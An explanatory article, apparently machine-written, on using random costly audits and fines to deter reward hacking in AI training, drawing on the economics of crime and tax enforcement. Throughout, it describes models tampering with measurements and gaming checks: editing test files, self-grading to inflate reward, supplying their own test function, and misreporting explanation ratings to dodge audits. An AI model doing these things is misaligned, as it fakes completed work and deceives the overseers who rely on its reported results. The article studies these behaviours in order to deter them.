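# Random costly audits of measured outcomes in AI training

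## How measured rewards can be falsified, and what an audit adds

A random costly audit is a resource-intensive check on a small, randomly chosen share of cases, backed by a penalty for cheating. Tax authorities have long used such audits. In AI training, developers reward a model according to an automatic measurement of its work, and the model can learn to falsify that measurement. An audit establishes what actually happened in one attempt, but it takes far more resources than the automatic measurement, so developers can audit only some attempts. They have to decide how many to check and what to do when a measurement turns out to be false.

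### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt, from the prompt to the reward, is an episode. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Training reinforces whatever behaviour precedes a high reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

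*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a language model trained with automatically checked rewards. For competition programming, the reward came from running the model's code against a fixed set of test cases, and for mathematics, from comparing its final answer with the known one. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of more than five million attempts. Auditing 1% of them would have required about 53,000 costly checks.

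DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges an attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. The group-relative advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average reward:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)

Many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

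Suppose a policy makes four attempts at one programming problem. Attempt A solves it, B and C fail, and D doesn't solve it but edits the test file so that the tests pass. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, so A and D each have an advantage of +0.5, while B and C each have −0.5. Training therefore pushes the policy equally towards writing correct code and editing test files. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, doubles them without changing their signs.

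If all four attempts had edited the test file, all four would have earned 1 and every advantage would have been zero. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, notes this loss of signal as a general drawback of comparing attempts within a group. A policy that always cheats successfully therefore gets no signal to change and keeps cheating.

### When the measurement and the truth part ways

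For example, a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs software by itself) might receive a reward of 1 when the test run reports a pass and 0 otherwise. That report is the measured outcome. The true outcome is whether the software does what the task asked for. Honest work succeeds with probability *s* = 0.6, and the tests correctly report whether it succeeded. Tampering, such as overwriting the tests, always produces a reported pass but leaves the task undone.

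Honest work therefore earns 0.6 on average and tampering earns 1. Suppose the policy tampers in a share *t* of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.6 + 0.4*t*. In a large group a tampering attempt lands 0.4(1 − *t*) above that average, and honest attempts land 0.4*t* below it on average. As long as the policy does some of both, training moves it towards tampering. (A policy that never once tries tampering has nothing to reinforce.)

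The true success rate meanwhile is 0.6(1 − *t*). When a tenth of attempts tamper, the tests report 64% success and the agent has done 54% of the tasks. When half of them tamper, the figures are 80% and 30%. A developer watching the reward sees steady improvement, and more careful study of the same record will not help: Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a training record with no evidence of correctness beyond the cheap check's verdicts cannot reveal whether false passes exist. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that DeepSeek used.)

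*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question and then graded its own answer, with the grade serving as its reward. Reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the comparison conditions, reward and accuracy kept moving together. The inflation varied with the task, and self-grading is an easy arrangement to abuse.

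Models can also learn to falsify rewards on ordinary coding tasks. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In one, the model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it learned to overwrite the target in its solution file. The other used programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The grader would run a test function supplied in the response, so the model learned to supply one. After a period of training without audits, about a quarter of attempts on each task passed the routine check without solving the problem. The models were small, with three and four billion parameters.

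Developers can make rewards harder to falsify by removing known shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists visible tests, uncleaned version histories, and test harnesses that the agent can modify. Its developers removed what they could before training and cut network access where the task did not need it. This reduced the obvious leaks but was not enough, because a policy that keeps improving may find shortcuts that nobody listed in advance. An audit does not depend on such a list, because the auditor checks whether one finished attempt completed the task.

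### What counts as tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gave the usual definition of measurement tampering before much of it had turned up in practice. An AI system tampers when it subverts several measurements of a desired outcome at once, creating the appearance of success without the outcome. The paper's glossary adds that the measurements must be robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance.

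One test case from Roger and colleagues is a short computer program with a diamond in a vault. Three measurements report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In what the researchers call a real positive, the diamond is there and all three measurements come out positive. In a fake positive, one piece of code removes the diamond, a hard rock takes its place, and other code falsifies the shine reading and the printed description, so all three measurements still come out positive. The researchers built these fake positives into the data themselves. No AI system had produced them to earn a reward, and the paper presents tampering as something more capable models might do.

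The term "tampering" has since been used more loosely. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies it to any exploitation of the feedback channel that produces illusory gains, and refers to agents that disabled the assertions in a test, leaked the answer labels or falsified intermediate metrics. In this wider sense, which fits the coding agent with its single test report, tampering means interfering with the measurement to make the measured outcome look good, instead of doing the task.

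A hack is broader and includes any episode that passes the routine check although the true outcome is bad. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one. It passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has changed the tests, which were too weak to catch the error.

Tampering also differs from an honest mistake, in which a judge examines the real work but misjudges it. Honest mistakes can affect good and bad work alike. Tampering changes what the judge examines, so the error always favours the agent, and training makes such errors more frequent.

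### Ground truth for a few episodes

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote an informal essay about using expensive evaluation on only a few episodes, which he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in a small fraction of episodes, but its performance in all of them counts. Christiano returned to the idea with Dario Amodei and others in a research agenda on AI safety. One experiment they suggested was to show the reward in a random 10% of episodes and see whether the agent learned almost as fast as when it saw the reward in every episode.

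In its discussion of oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses mostly on how slow careful human evaluation is. A cleaning robot would have to learn quicker stand-ins for it, such as whether any dirt is visible. But the paper also suggests that careful evaluation can discourage cheating. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, it satisfies the stand-in, but the stand-in no longer matches the careful evaluation. If the careful evaluation is what finally counts, the robot gains nothing by hiding the mess.

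Early experiments confirmed that agents can learn from scarce evaluation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. Human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for it to learn Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the games' own reward. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Finn and colleagues rewarded agents in only some settings and found that experience in the unrewarded settings still improved how well a skill generalized. Neither group set out to catch an agent falsifying evaluations that were plentiful.

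A theory published the same year came closer to auditing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of a situation from the reward the agent observes there, which can differ. Its real-life example is a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

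Their first result limits how far an agent can reduce its regret, which is the true reward it misses compared with the best possible behaviour. If rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every world with another in which good situations are bad, bad ones are good, and the corruption is reversed so that the observed rewards are identical. The robot therefore cannot tell from its observed rewards whether the shower's reward is corrupt and the cake-baking reward is accurate, or the other way round.

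Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot easily escape this, because the agent learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation. If the shower gives a falsely high reward, the agent never gets evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied agents that can also learn about a situation from outside it. If corruption affects at most *q* situations, such an agent can learn the true reward of every situation, provided it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different places, where a majority vote gives the true reward. Occasional careful evaluation meets this condition, because the supervisor can evaluate the shower while the robot is back in the laboratory.

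An auditor who reruns the test file that the coding agent edited will see the same false pass, so the audit has to use a clean copy of the tests or other evidence beyond the agent's reach. Roger and colleagues assumed that no such check exists. In their setting, overseers cannot obtain the truth for even a subset of the difficult cases, because they do not understand what the AI system did. Auditing assumes, more optimistically, that the truth can be obtained with enough effort. That is reasonable for a programming problem with a full test suite in reserve, but much less obviously so for a long research project.

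### Three jobs for an audit

Suppose the coding agent's developers do have such a check, which always establishes the truth, but can afford to run it in only a few episodes. They might want it for deterrence, correction or estimation.

Audits deter tampering when they make its average reward lower than that of honest work. The developers audit a reported pass with probability *p*, the audit rate. If they find that the pass was false, they take away the episode's reward and subtract a fine *F* as well. With a large enough fine, even a low audit rate can bring the average reward for tampering below the 0.6 that honest work earns. A taxpayer can calculate this before filing a return, but a policy in training usually cannot unless its prompts mention the audits. The policy's probabilities change only as rewards arrive, so the audits have to catch some tampering before they can discourage any.

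Correction repairs the reward of the episode that the auditor checked. In the group of four attempts above, an audit of attempt D would replace its reward of 1 with 0. The group's average would fall to 0.25, D's advantage would go from +0.5 to −0.25, and honest attempt A's would rise to +0.75. With a fine of 1, D's reward and advantage would both be −1. But unaudited attempts keep their false rewards. If developers audit 5% of episodes and take back false rewards without a fine, tampering still has an average reward of 0.95, far above 0.6. Inverse-propensity weighting can correct for this by dividing each correction by the probability of the audit. A caught episode then loses 20 instead of 1 and ends at −19, so the average over all tampering episodes is zero, as if the developers had audited every one.

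Auditing a random sample of reported passes gives an estimate of how common tampering is, which the pass rate alone cannot provide. If about 16 in every 100 sampled passes turn out to be false, the coding agent in the example is tampering in roughly one attempt in ten. This estimate requires episodes to be selected at random, but it does not require a fine.

These purposes can call for different audits. Li and colleagues, who wanted to suppress hacks, gave priority to auditing prompts where few attempts had passed, because training reinforces an unchecked hack most strongly there. They contrast this with earlier work by Sakib and colleagues, who wanted precise estimates of the training signal and favoured prompts with many passes. To measure how much hacking remained, Li and colleagues ran the expensive check on every training attempt, for measurement only, rather than relying on their audits.

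## Economic theory of deterrence: how often to audit and how hard to punish

The economic theory of how audits deter people comes mostly from studies of crime and tax evasion. Its models compare what a person gains by breaking a rule with what the person expects to lose. The same comparison gives the lowest audit rate at which the coding agent no longer gains, on average, from tampering.

### Crime as a choice

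The modern theory starts with the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending their time and money on something else. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an offence is worth *Y* to the offender, and the authorities convict the offender with probability *p* and impose a fine *m*. The expected utility is then

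p·U(Y − m) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average amount of money, *Y* − *pm*, and so responds only to the probability multiplied by the fine. In an example from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected punishment of $100.

Catching offenders costs money, so Becker asked how many offences a society should permit. He added up the losses from a number of offences *O*:

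L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·m·O

Here *D* is the net harm from offences, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. The factor *b* is about zero for fines, which only transfer money. It is above 1 for prison, because other people pay for the guards and buildings.

Suppose the authorities halve *p* and double *m*. Risk-neutral offenders commit as many offences as before, so the harm and the cost of punishment stay the same, but the authorities spend less on catching people. They can repeat this as often as they like. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders a society would lose least by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the punishment to match. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly while convicting few offenders.

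### The taxpayer's choice

Tax evasion resembles tampering more closely than burglary does, because the taxpayer supplies the very figure that determines the payment. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a taxpayer who earns *W* and decides to declare *X*. The taxpayer owes tax at rate *θ* on declared income. With probability *p* the tax authority audits the return, discovers the true income and charges a higher rate *π* on whatever the taxpayer left out. The taxpayer chooses *X* to maximise

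(1 − p)·U(W − θX) + p·U(W − θX − π(W − X))

Hiding one unit of income saves the tax rate *θ* and costs the penalty rate *π* with probability *p*, so evasion pays if *pπ* < *θ*. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, evasion pays at any audit rate below 50%. Risk-averse taxpayers prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, but they too will hide some income under the same condition, because the risk doesn't matter when the amount hidden is very small. They hide less than a risk-neutral taxpayer, who will hide everything if hiding one unit pays. Raising either the audit rate or the penalty makes taxpayers declare more.

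The effect of the tax rate is harder to predict. If the government raises it from 30% to 40% and leaves the penalty at 60%, hiding income saves more, and evasion now pays at any audit rate below 67%. But the taxpayer is also poorer, and people generally take smaller gambles when they have less money (economists call this decreasing absolute risk aversion), so evasion could rise or fall.

In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki changed the model by making the fine proportional to the evaded tax instead of the evaded income. If caught evaders pay twice the tax they evaded, raising the tax rate from 30% to 40% raises the penalty from 60% to 80% of the evaded income, and evasion still pays only when the audit rate is below 50%. A higher tax rate then affects evasion only by making taxpayers poorer, which reduces evasion if risk aversion decreases with wealth. Piolatto and Rablen consider this assumption plausible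 both in theory and on the evidence. According to Balassone and Jones (1998), critics found the result so counterintuitive that many researchers looked for assumptions that would reverse it.

Yitzhaki's change is useful for setting fines in AI training. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 5 for some tasks and 1 for others. A fixed fine of 3 is three times the small reward but less than the large one, so tampering is more attractive on the high-reward tasks. If the fine is a multiple of the reward at stake, the size of the reward no longer affects whether tampering is worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to measure the fine *F* in units of the reward at stake.

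### The threshold for the coding agent

In the running example, the coding agent earns *s* = 0.6 on average for honest work. For now, the developers' audits are always right, so the agent keeps its reward for an honest pass whether or not they check it.

A tampering episode keeps its reward of 1 if the developers do not audit it and ends at −*F* if they do. At an audit rate of *p*, its average reward is

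(1 − p)·1 + p·(−F) = 1 − p(1 + F)

Tampering does not pay when this is no more than *s*. Rearranging gives the lowest sufficient audit rate:

p ≥ (1 − s)/(1 + F)

With *s* = 0.6, the developers have to audit 40% of reported passes if they impose no fine, 10% with a fine of 3, and 1% with a fine of 39. In a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, the 40% rate would mean about 2.1 million audits if every attempt were reported as a pass. If tasks paid 5 and the fine stayed at 3, the required rate would be 25%. Raising the fine to 15 would lower it to 10%.

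*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to a pair of models, one that solves problems and one that audits the solutions, and derives a condition of the same form. Its deterrence margin is the audit probability times the difference in reward between passing and failing an audit, minus the gain from misbehaving. For the coding agent, this is *p*(1 + *F*) − 0.4. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable. Training favours honest work when the margin is positive and tampering when it is negative. It favours neither when the margin is zero, so developers need to audit somewhat more often than the rate that brings the margin to zero.

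Harder tasks need more audits, because an agent that would probably fail honestly has more to gain by tampering:

| Honest success rate *s* | Audit rate with no fine | With a fine of 3 | With a fine of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 23.8% | 2.4% |

The success rate in the formula depends on the policy as well as the task, and it usually rises during training, so an audit rate that is high enough at the end of a run may be far too low at the beginning.

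Developers can also audit too little if they take *s* from the test reports. Tampering raises the reported success rate, so the more the agent tampers, the fewer audits seem necessary. When the coding agent tampers in half of its attempts, for example, the tests report 80% success. A developer who used that figure for *s* and set a fine of 3 would audit 5% of passes, although deterrence requires 10%.

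Inverse-propensity weighting does not require knowing *s*. It is equivalent to a fine of *F* = 1/*p* − 1, which is 9 when the audit rate *p* is 10%, and it makes tampering no better than honest work even on an impossible task. The method closely resembles the legal rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), a survey of the economics of enforcement, traces that rule to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

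Bentham's rule sets a precise fine because some harmful acts are worth committing. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness. If the food is worth more to that person than to the owner, a fine that prevents the act does damage. A developer has no reason to allow any tampering, so if audits are always right, a fine larger than necessary does no such damage.

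### Rare severe audits and frequent mild ones

An audit rate of 40% without a fine, 10% with a fine of 3 and 1% with a fine of 39 all reduce the average reward for tampering by 0.4, so Becker's theory predicts that they deter equally well. Economists often summarize this trade-off by saying that deterrence depends only on the probability of being caught times the fine, *p*·*F*. In the coding example the relevant quantity is *p*(1 + *F*), because a caught episode also loses its reward. The difference matters when audits are frequent. Auditing 30% of passes with a fine of 1 and auditing 1% with a fine of 30 have the same *p*·*F*, but the first reduces the average reward for tampering by 0.6 and the second by only 0.31.

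*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the equivalence in training and found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare harsh ones. The experiment held *p*·*F* constant, but its audits also replaced inflated scores with accurate ones, so the expected total loss rose with the audit rate.

The equivalence holds only if potential cheaters are risk-neutral and know the true audit rate. It also requires that the authorities can raise the fine without limit and never punish an honest person, and that the penalties still give someone who has cheated a little a reason not to cheat more.

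**Risk neutrality.** Becker showed that a given percentage increase in the fine deters risk-averse people more than the same percentage increase in the probability of conviction. For people who like risk, the increase in probability deters more. He cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States in which the probability usually had the larger effect, and inferred that the offenders liked risk. The estimates don't establish this, because people who knew their chances of arrest better than the likely sentence could produce the same pattern.

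Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, proved that when people are risk-averse, the best fine may be below the maximum. Risk aversion makes a large fine deter people more than its average cost would suggest, which is an argument for rare, severe punishment, but it also makes the risk itself a burden on those who still offend. For a person who has 100 and whose utility is the square root of their money, a 50% chance of a fine of 19 lowers expected utility by 0.5, and so does a 5% chance of losing all 100. The two threats deter equally, but the state collects an average of 9.5 per offender from the first and only 5 from the second. The difference of 4.5 corresponds to the added burden of bearing the larger risk. If enough people still offend, this loss can outweigh the money saved on enforcement.

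A policy in training has no such attitude to risk. Reinforcement learning normally aims at the highest average reward, which makes a guaranteed loss of 0.4 equivalent to a 1% chance of losing 40. A lower reward also does not impoverish anyone, so Polinsky and Shavell's reason for moderate fines does not apply. A finished model that reads about audits in its prompt is less predictable, because the training objective does not determine how it will respond to a small stated chance of a large penalty.

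**Correct beliefs about the audit rate.** A taxpayer who thinks the authority audits 1% of returns will act on that figure even if the true one is 10%. Training doesn't depend on such a belief, because the true rate determines how often tampering loses its reward. But audits must catch tampering often enough for this to work. Each training step for DeepSeek-R1 used 512 attempts. If the policy tampered in a tenth of them, developers who audited 40% of passes would catch about 20 tampering attempts per step. At 1% they would catch about one every two steps. Matching fines would keep the average penalty the same, but the penalties would be rare and large, and the policy might tamper for several steps before the first one.

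**Unlimited fines.** Nobody can pay more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell show that with risk-neutral offenders the best fine is therefore a person's entire wealth. If the fine were lower, the authorities could raise it and audit less while keeping deterrence constant. Once the fine is at this ceiling, any further cut in audits leads to more offences. In the running example, if developers could not impose a fine above 3, they would need an audit rate of at least 10% to deter tampering.

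A person can be fined only as much as they can pay, but penalties in AI training have no such limit because developers choose the reward values. Becker observed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A training program will subtract whatever penalty it is set to, whether 3 or 39, although a human auditor who knew the penalty might still hesitate to fail an output. Punishing a policy also requires no prisons. According to *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, authorities also have good reason to avoid maximal penalties when some offenders are harder to catch than others and the authorities cannot tell which in advance. Random audits that are always right remove that variation, because every false pass has the same chance of being caught.

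Some training algorithms reimpose a ceiling on punishment, including the versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 attempts at one problem tamper, 15 escape an audit and earn 1, and the developers catch the other. After the division, the caught attempt's advantage is −3.87 whether the fine is 3 or 39, because the larger fine increases the standard deviation in the same proportion as the caught attempt's distance below the group's average. Developers who cut the audit rate from 10% to 1% and raised the fine to compensate would get much less deterrence than the formula predicts.

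Auditors weaken deterrence both when they clear the guilty and when they convict the innocent. The first error lowers the expected fine for breaking the rule and the second raises the expected fine for obeying it, so each narrows the difference between the two. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, that difference is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the two error probabilities. If an auditor wrongly clears 20% of the guilty people it checks and wrongly convicts 10% of the innocent, only 70% of the deterrence is left.

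If people are risk-neutral, mistaken audits alone do not upset the equivalence between frequent audits with small fines and rare audits with large ones. Suppose audits wrongly condemn 5% of the coding agent's honest passes. Auditing 40% of passes without a fine lowers the average reward for an honest pass by 0.02, and so does auditing 1% with a fine of 39. But under the second scheme, one correct solution in 2,000 receives a reward of −39, and training then pushes the policy away from code that worked. The developers' control over the reward does not protect them from this, and the size of the fine now matters in a way it did not when every audit was right. If the auditor can miss tampering, a large fine also gives a policy more to gain from hiding it.

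**A reason to stop at a small offence.** Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence. Suppose the coding agent has a task with ten tests, and it could pass nine honestly but edits the tenth. If any tampering brings a fine of 39, editing all ten tests brings the same fine as editing one, so the agent gains nothing by doing the rest of the work properly.

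A graded scale of fines would restore the difference. In human law this often means reducing the penalty for the smaller offence, because the penalty for the larger one is already at its maximum. Polinsky and Shavell note that this may deter small offences too little. A developer can instead keep the fine of 39 for one edited test and increase it for each additional one, as long as the training algorithm does not cancel the increase. The auditor then has to establish how much the agent tampered as well as whether it did.

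The authorities can also make the worse offence more likely to be discovered. Polinsky and Shavell suggest putting more police effort into catching kidnappers who kill their victims than those who do not. Developers could similarly audit an episode more often when the agent has changed many test files, but they would then no longer be choosing episodes by chance alone.

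## Economic theory of audit rules: which reports to check, and whether the auditor will follow through

An auditor with limited resources has to decide which reports to check as well as how many. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly for loans, insurance and taxes, where one side knows what happened and the other has to pay to find out. Many of their models assume that the auditor can commit to a rule in advance and will follow it even when an audit is no longer worth its cost. Without that commitment, audits that deter lying tend to stop, because an auditor who never finds a lie has little reason to keep checking.

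### Checking only bad news

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why firms so often borrow at a fixed repayment instead of sharing profits with investors. In his model, only the borrower sees how much a project earned, and verifying the amount costs money. Before the project starts, the two sides agree which outcomes to verify and how much the borrower will pay after each outcome.

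Suppose a farmer borrows from an investor and owes 60 after a harvest worth 100 but only 50 after one worth 80. If the investor inspected neither harvest, the farmer would always claim 80. The payment therefore has to be the same for every harvest that isn't inspected. In Townsend's model the farmer bears the cost of inspection, so the farmer will ask for an inspection only if that cost plus the payment afterwards is less than the fixed payment.

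The two sides also want to share risk, and a lower payment helps the farmer most when the harvest is poor. Townsend proved that, under his assumptions, the best non-random rule is to verify every outcome below some cut-off and none above it. This is a debt contract, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum in normal times and outsiders examine the books only after a default. Insurance with a deductible has the same form, since the policyholder bears small losses and the insurer investigates only larger ones.

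### What randomness adds

The farmer's loan also shows why an investor might inspect at random. Suppose the harvest is worth 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The farmer owes 60 after a good harvest and 20 after a bad one, so a farmer with a good harvest can save 40 by claiming a bad one. The investor pays 10 for each inspection. If an inspection exposes a lie, the investor takes the whole harvest, which is all the farmer has.

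Under the non-random rule, the investor inspects every claim of a bad harvest, at an average cost of 5 a year. Fewer inspections would be enough to keep the farmer honest. If the investor inspects each claim with probability *p*, a farmer who lies keeps 80 if not inspected and nothing if inspected, for an average of 80(1 − *p*). A farmer who tells the truth keeps 40. Lying is no longer profitable once *p* reaches 1/2, so the investor can halve the number of inspections.

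The investor can save still more on inspections by paying farmers whose bad harvests are confirmed. Suppose a farmer who claims a bad harvest hands over all 40 if nobody inspects, but receives 20 from the investor if an inspection confirms the claim. A farmer who lies now keeps 60 without an inspection and nothing with one, so the investor needs to inspect only a third of the claims. An honest farmer with a bad harvest pays 40 two times in three and receives 20 one time in three, so the average payment is still 20.

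| Rule for claims of a bad harvest | Share inspected | Honest farmer pays without inspection | Honest farmer pays after inspection | Average inspection cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every claim | 100% | – | 20 | 5 |
| Inspect at random | 50% | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Inspect at random and reward honesty | 33% | 40 | −20 | 1.67 |

The reward helps because it moves money from the case in which a liar escapes to a case that only honest farmers reach. A farmer who dislikes risk would object to terms this extreme, but smaller rewards work the same way.

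Townsend proved that random inspection can beat the non-random rule. When the investor inspects every report of a bad harvest, a farmer with a good harvest does strictly better by being honest than by lying. The investor can therefore inspect slightly less often without changing anyone's behaviour, and the saving makes the farmer better off. Townsend acknowledged that this weakens his explanation of debt, which depends on ruling out random inspection.

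Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out efficient schemes for collecting payment from people whose wealth is unknown, assuming both sides are risk-neutral. In these schemes, people who declare more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited. Audits are random, and people who are audited get a rebate. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, likewise showed for taxes and insurance that, in very general circumstances, the authority should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Real contracts seldom include such rewards.

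### Agents that overstate

A borrower or taxpayer gains by understating, so auditors should check low reports. A coding agent gains by overstating and earns nothing from a reported failure, so developers can audit only reported passes. The counterpart of Townsend's rule would be to audit every pass, or 60 audits per 100 attempts if the agent works honestly and succeeds 60% of the time. With a fine of 3, auditing a random tenth of passes, or 6 per 100 attempts, reaches the deterrence threshold.

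Developers could also copy the reward for honesty. Suppose they give 0.67 for an unaudited pass, 4 for a pass that an audit confirms and 0 for one that it exposes as false. At an audit rate of 10%, an honest pass earns 1 on average. Tampering earns about 0.6, which is no more than honest work earns on average when failed attempts are included. This scheme uses a bonus instead of a fine, but in both schemes a confirmed pass earns 4 more than an exposed one, and that difference multiplied by the audit rate deters tampering.

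The investor needed the bonus because a farmer can lose no more than the harvest. Developers have less need for it because they face no such limit on fines. When audits are always right, a fine also leaves every honest pass with the same reward, whereas the bonus gives honest passes rewards ranging from 0.67 to 4.

### Reports that change with the rule

If the chance of an audit depends on what the agent reports, the agent can lower that chance by changing its report. Suppose the coding agent earns 0.1 points for each of ten tests passed, and honest work averages 0.6. If developers audit only perfect scores, the agent can fake nine passes and collect 0.9 without risking an audit.

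*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in the explanations that language models give for their answers. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. In a hiring question, the parts might be a candidate's lateness and the job's requirements. An auditor tests a rating by replacing that part of the input three times and measuring the share of replacements that change the answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that share.

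If the auditor chooses which parts to test without looking at the ratings, honest ratings give the lowest expected penalty. Concentrating tests on the parts that the model rates as important saves effort, but under the same penalty formula it can reward the model for rating a part too low. For example, suppose that replacing a part changes the answer half of the time. Three replacements can never show a rate of exactly one half, so an honest rating of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083 whenever the auditor tests the part. The model can avoid this penalty by rating the part zero, because the auditor then doesn't test it.

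Zhang and colleagues computed the best ratings for an idealised agent on 4,000 cases. When audits were proportional to the ratings, the agent set 36.9% of the ratings to zero and gave the true value for the rest. When the agent also received a bonus for each influence that it reported and the auditor tested, it instead claimed influence for parts that had none. When audits ignored the ratings, every rating was truthful. When the auditor spread 10% of its tests evenly over all parts and based the rest on the ratings, about 98% of ratings were truthful. The pattern was the same under two other penalty formulas.

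Five commercial language models responded to the same incentives when given a list of the expected payoff of each possible report. They nearly always chose to hide influences under the proportional rule and to tell the truth when audits ignored the ratings. Without the list, they were much less strategic. The experiment did not train the models, so it cannot show whether a policy would learn to hide influences by trial and error. In repeated rounds with feedback, however, the models hid more under the proportional rule.

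For the coding agent, the equivalent of the 10% compromise is to give every reported pass a minimum chance of being audited, whatever features developers use to target the remaining audits.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, looked for the best audit rule when many agents can submit overstated reports. One of their motivating examples is applicants for social benefits, who may claim to qualify when they do not. The auditor announces an audit probability for each possible report, and the agents then settle into an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only their own report. If there are several equilibria, Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle into the one that is worst for the auditor.

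Their simplest example has two types of agent in equal numbers. An agent gets 1 for reporting the low type and 2 for reporting the high type, but loses 4 if an audit shows that it overstated. If the auditor checks a fraction *p* of high reports, a low type gets 2 − 4*p* on average by overstating and 1 by telling the truth. Low types therefore all overstate when the auditor checks less than 25% of high reports, and none do when it checks more. At exactly 25% they are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie. With the example's other values, the auditor then gets 0.25 per agent, compared with almost 1.875 at a rate just above 25%. No rate is best, because any rate above 25% can be lowered slightly and still deter lying with fewer audits.

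With more than two types, the agents divide at a cut-off. Those above it tell the truth, and those below it all choose whichever false report pays best. To make every false report worth the same amount *u*, the auditor sets the audit rate for report *k* at

p_k = (payment for k − u) / (penalty for k)

In the coding example with partial scores, *u* is the 0.6 that honest work earns, and the penalty is the lost reward plus the fine of 3. The developers would audit 10% of perfect scores, 7.7% of scores of nine and 2.7% of scores of seven, so faking nine passes would be no better than faking ten. They could ignore scores of six or below.

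Das and colleagues proved that the auditor can get as close as it likes to the best possible result by comparing a small set of rules built from this formula. Computing time grows only with the square of the number of possible reports. They also proved that larger penalties can only help the auditor, because it can then audit less often without changing the agents' behaviour, as in Becker's model. The auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of reports before choosing audit rates, provided that penalties do not rise faster than payments in percentage terms.

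Those results apply when the auditor pays for each audit and can carry out as many as it wants. A fixed number of audits creates an additional danger, because widespread lying can then sustain itself, as honesty can. In the example with two types, suppose the auditor can audit 20 of every 100 agents. If everyone is honest, 50 agents report the high type and the auditor can check 40% of them, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone reports the high type, the same 20 audits cover only 20% of the reports, and agents still gain by lying.

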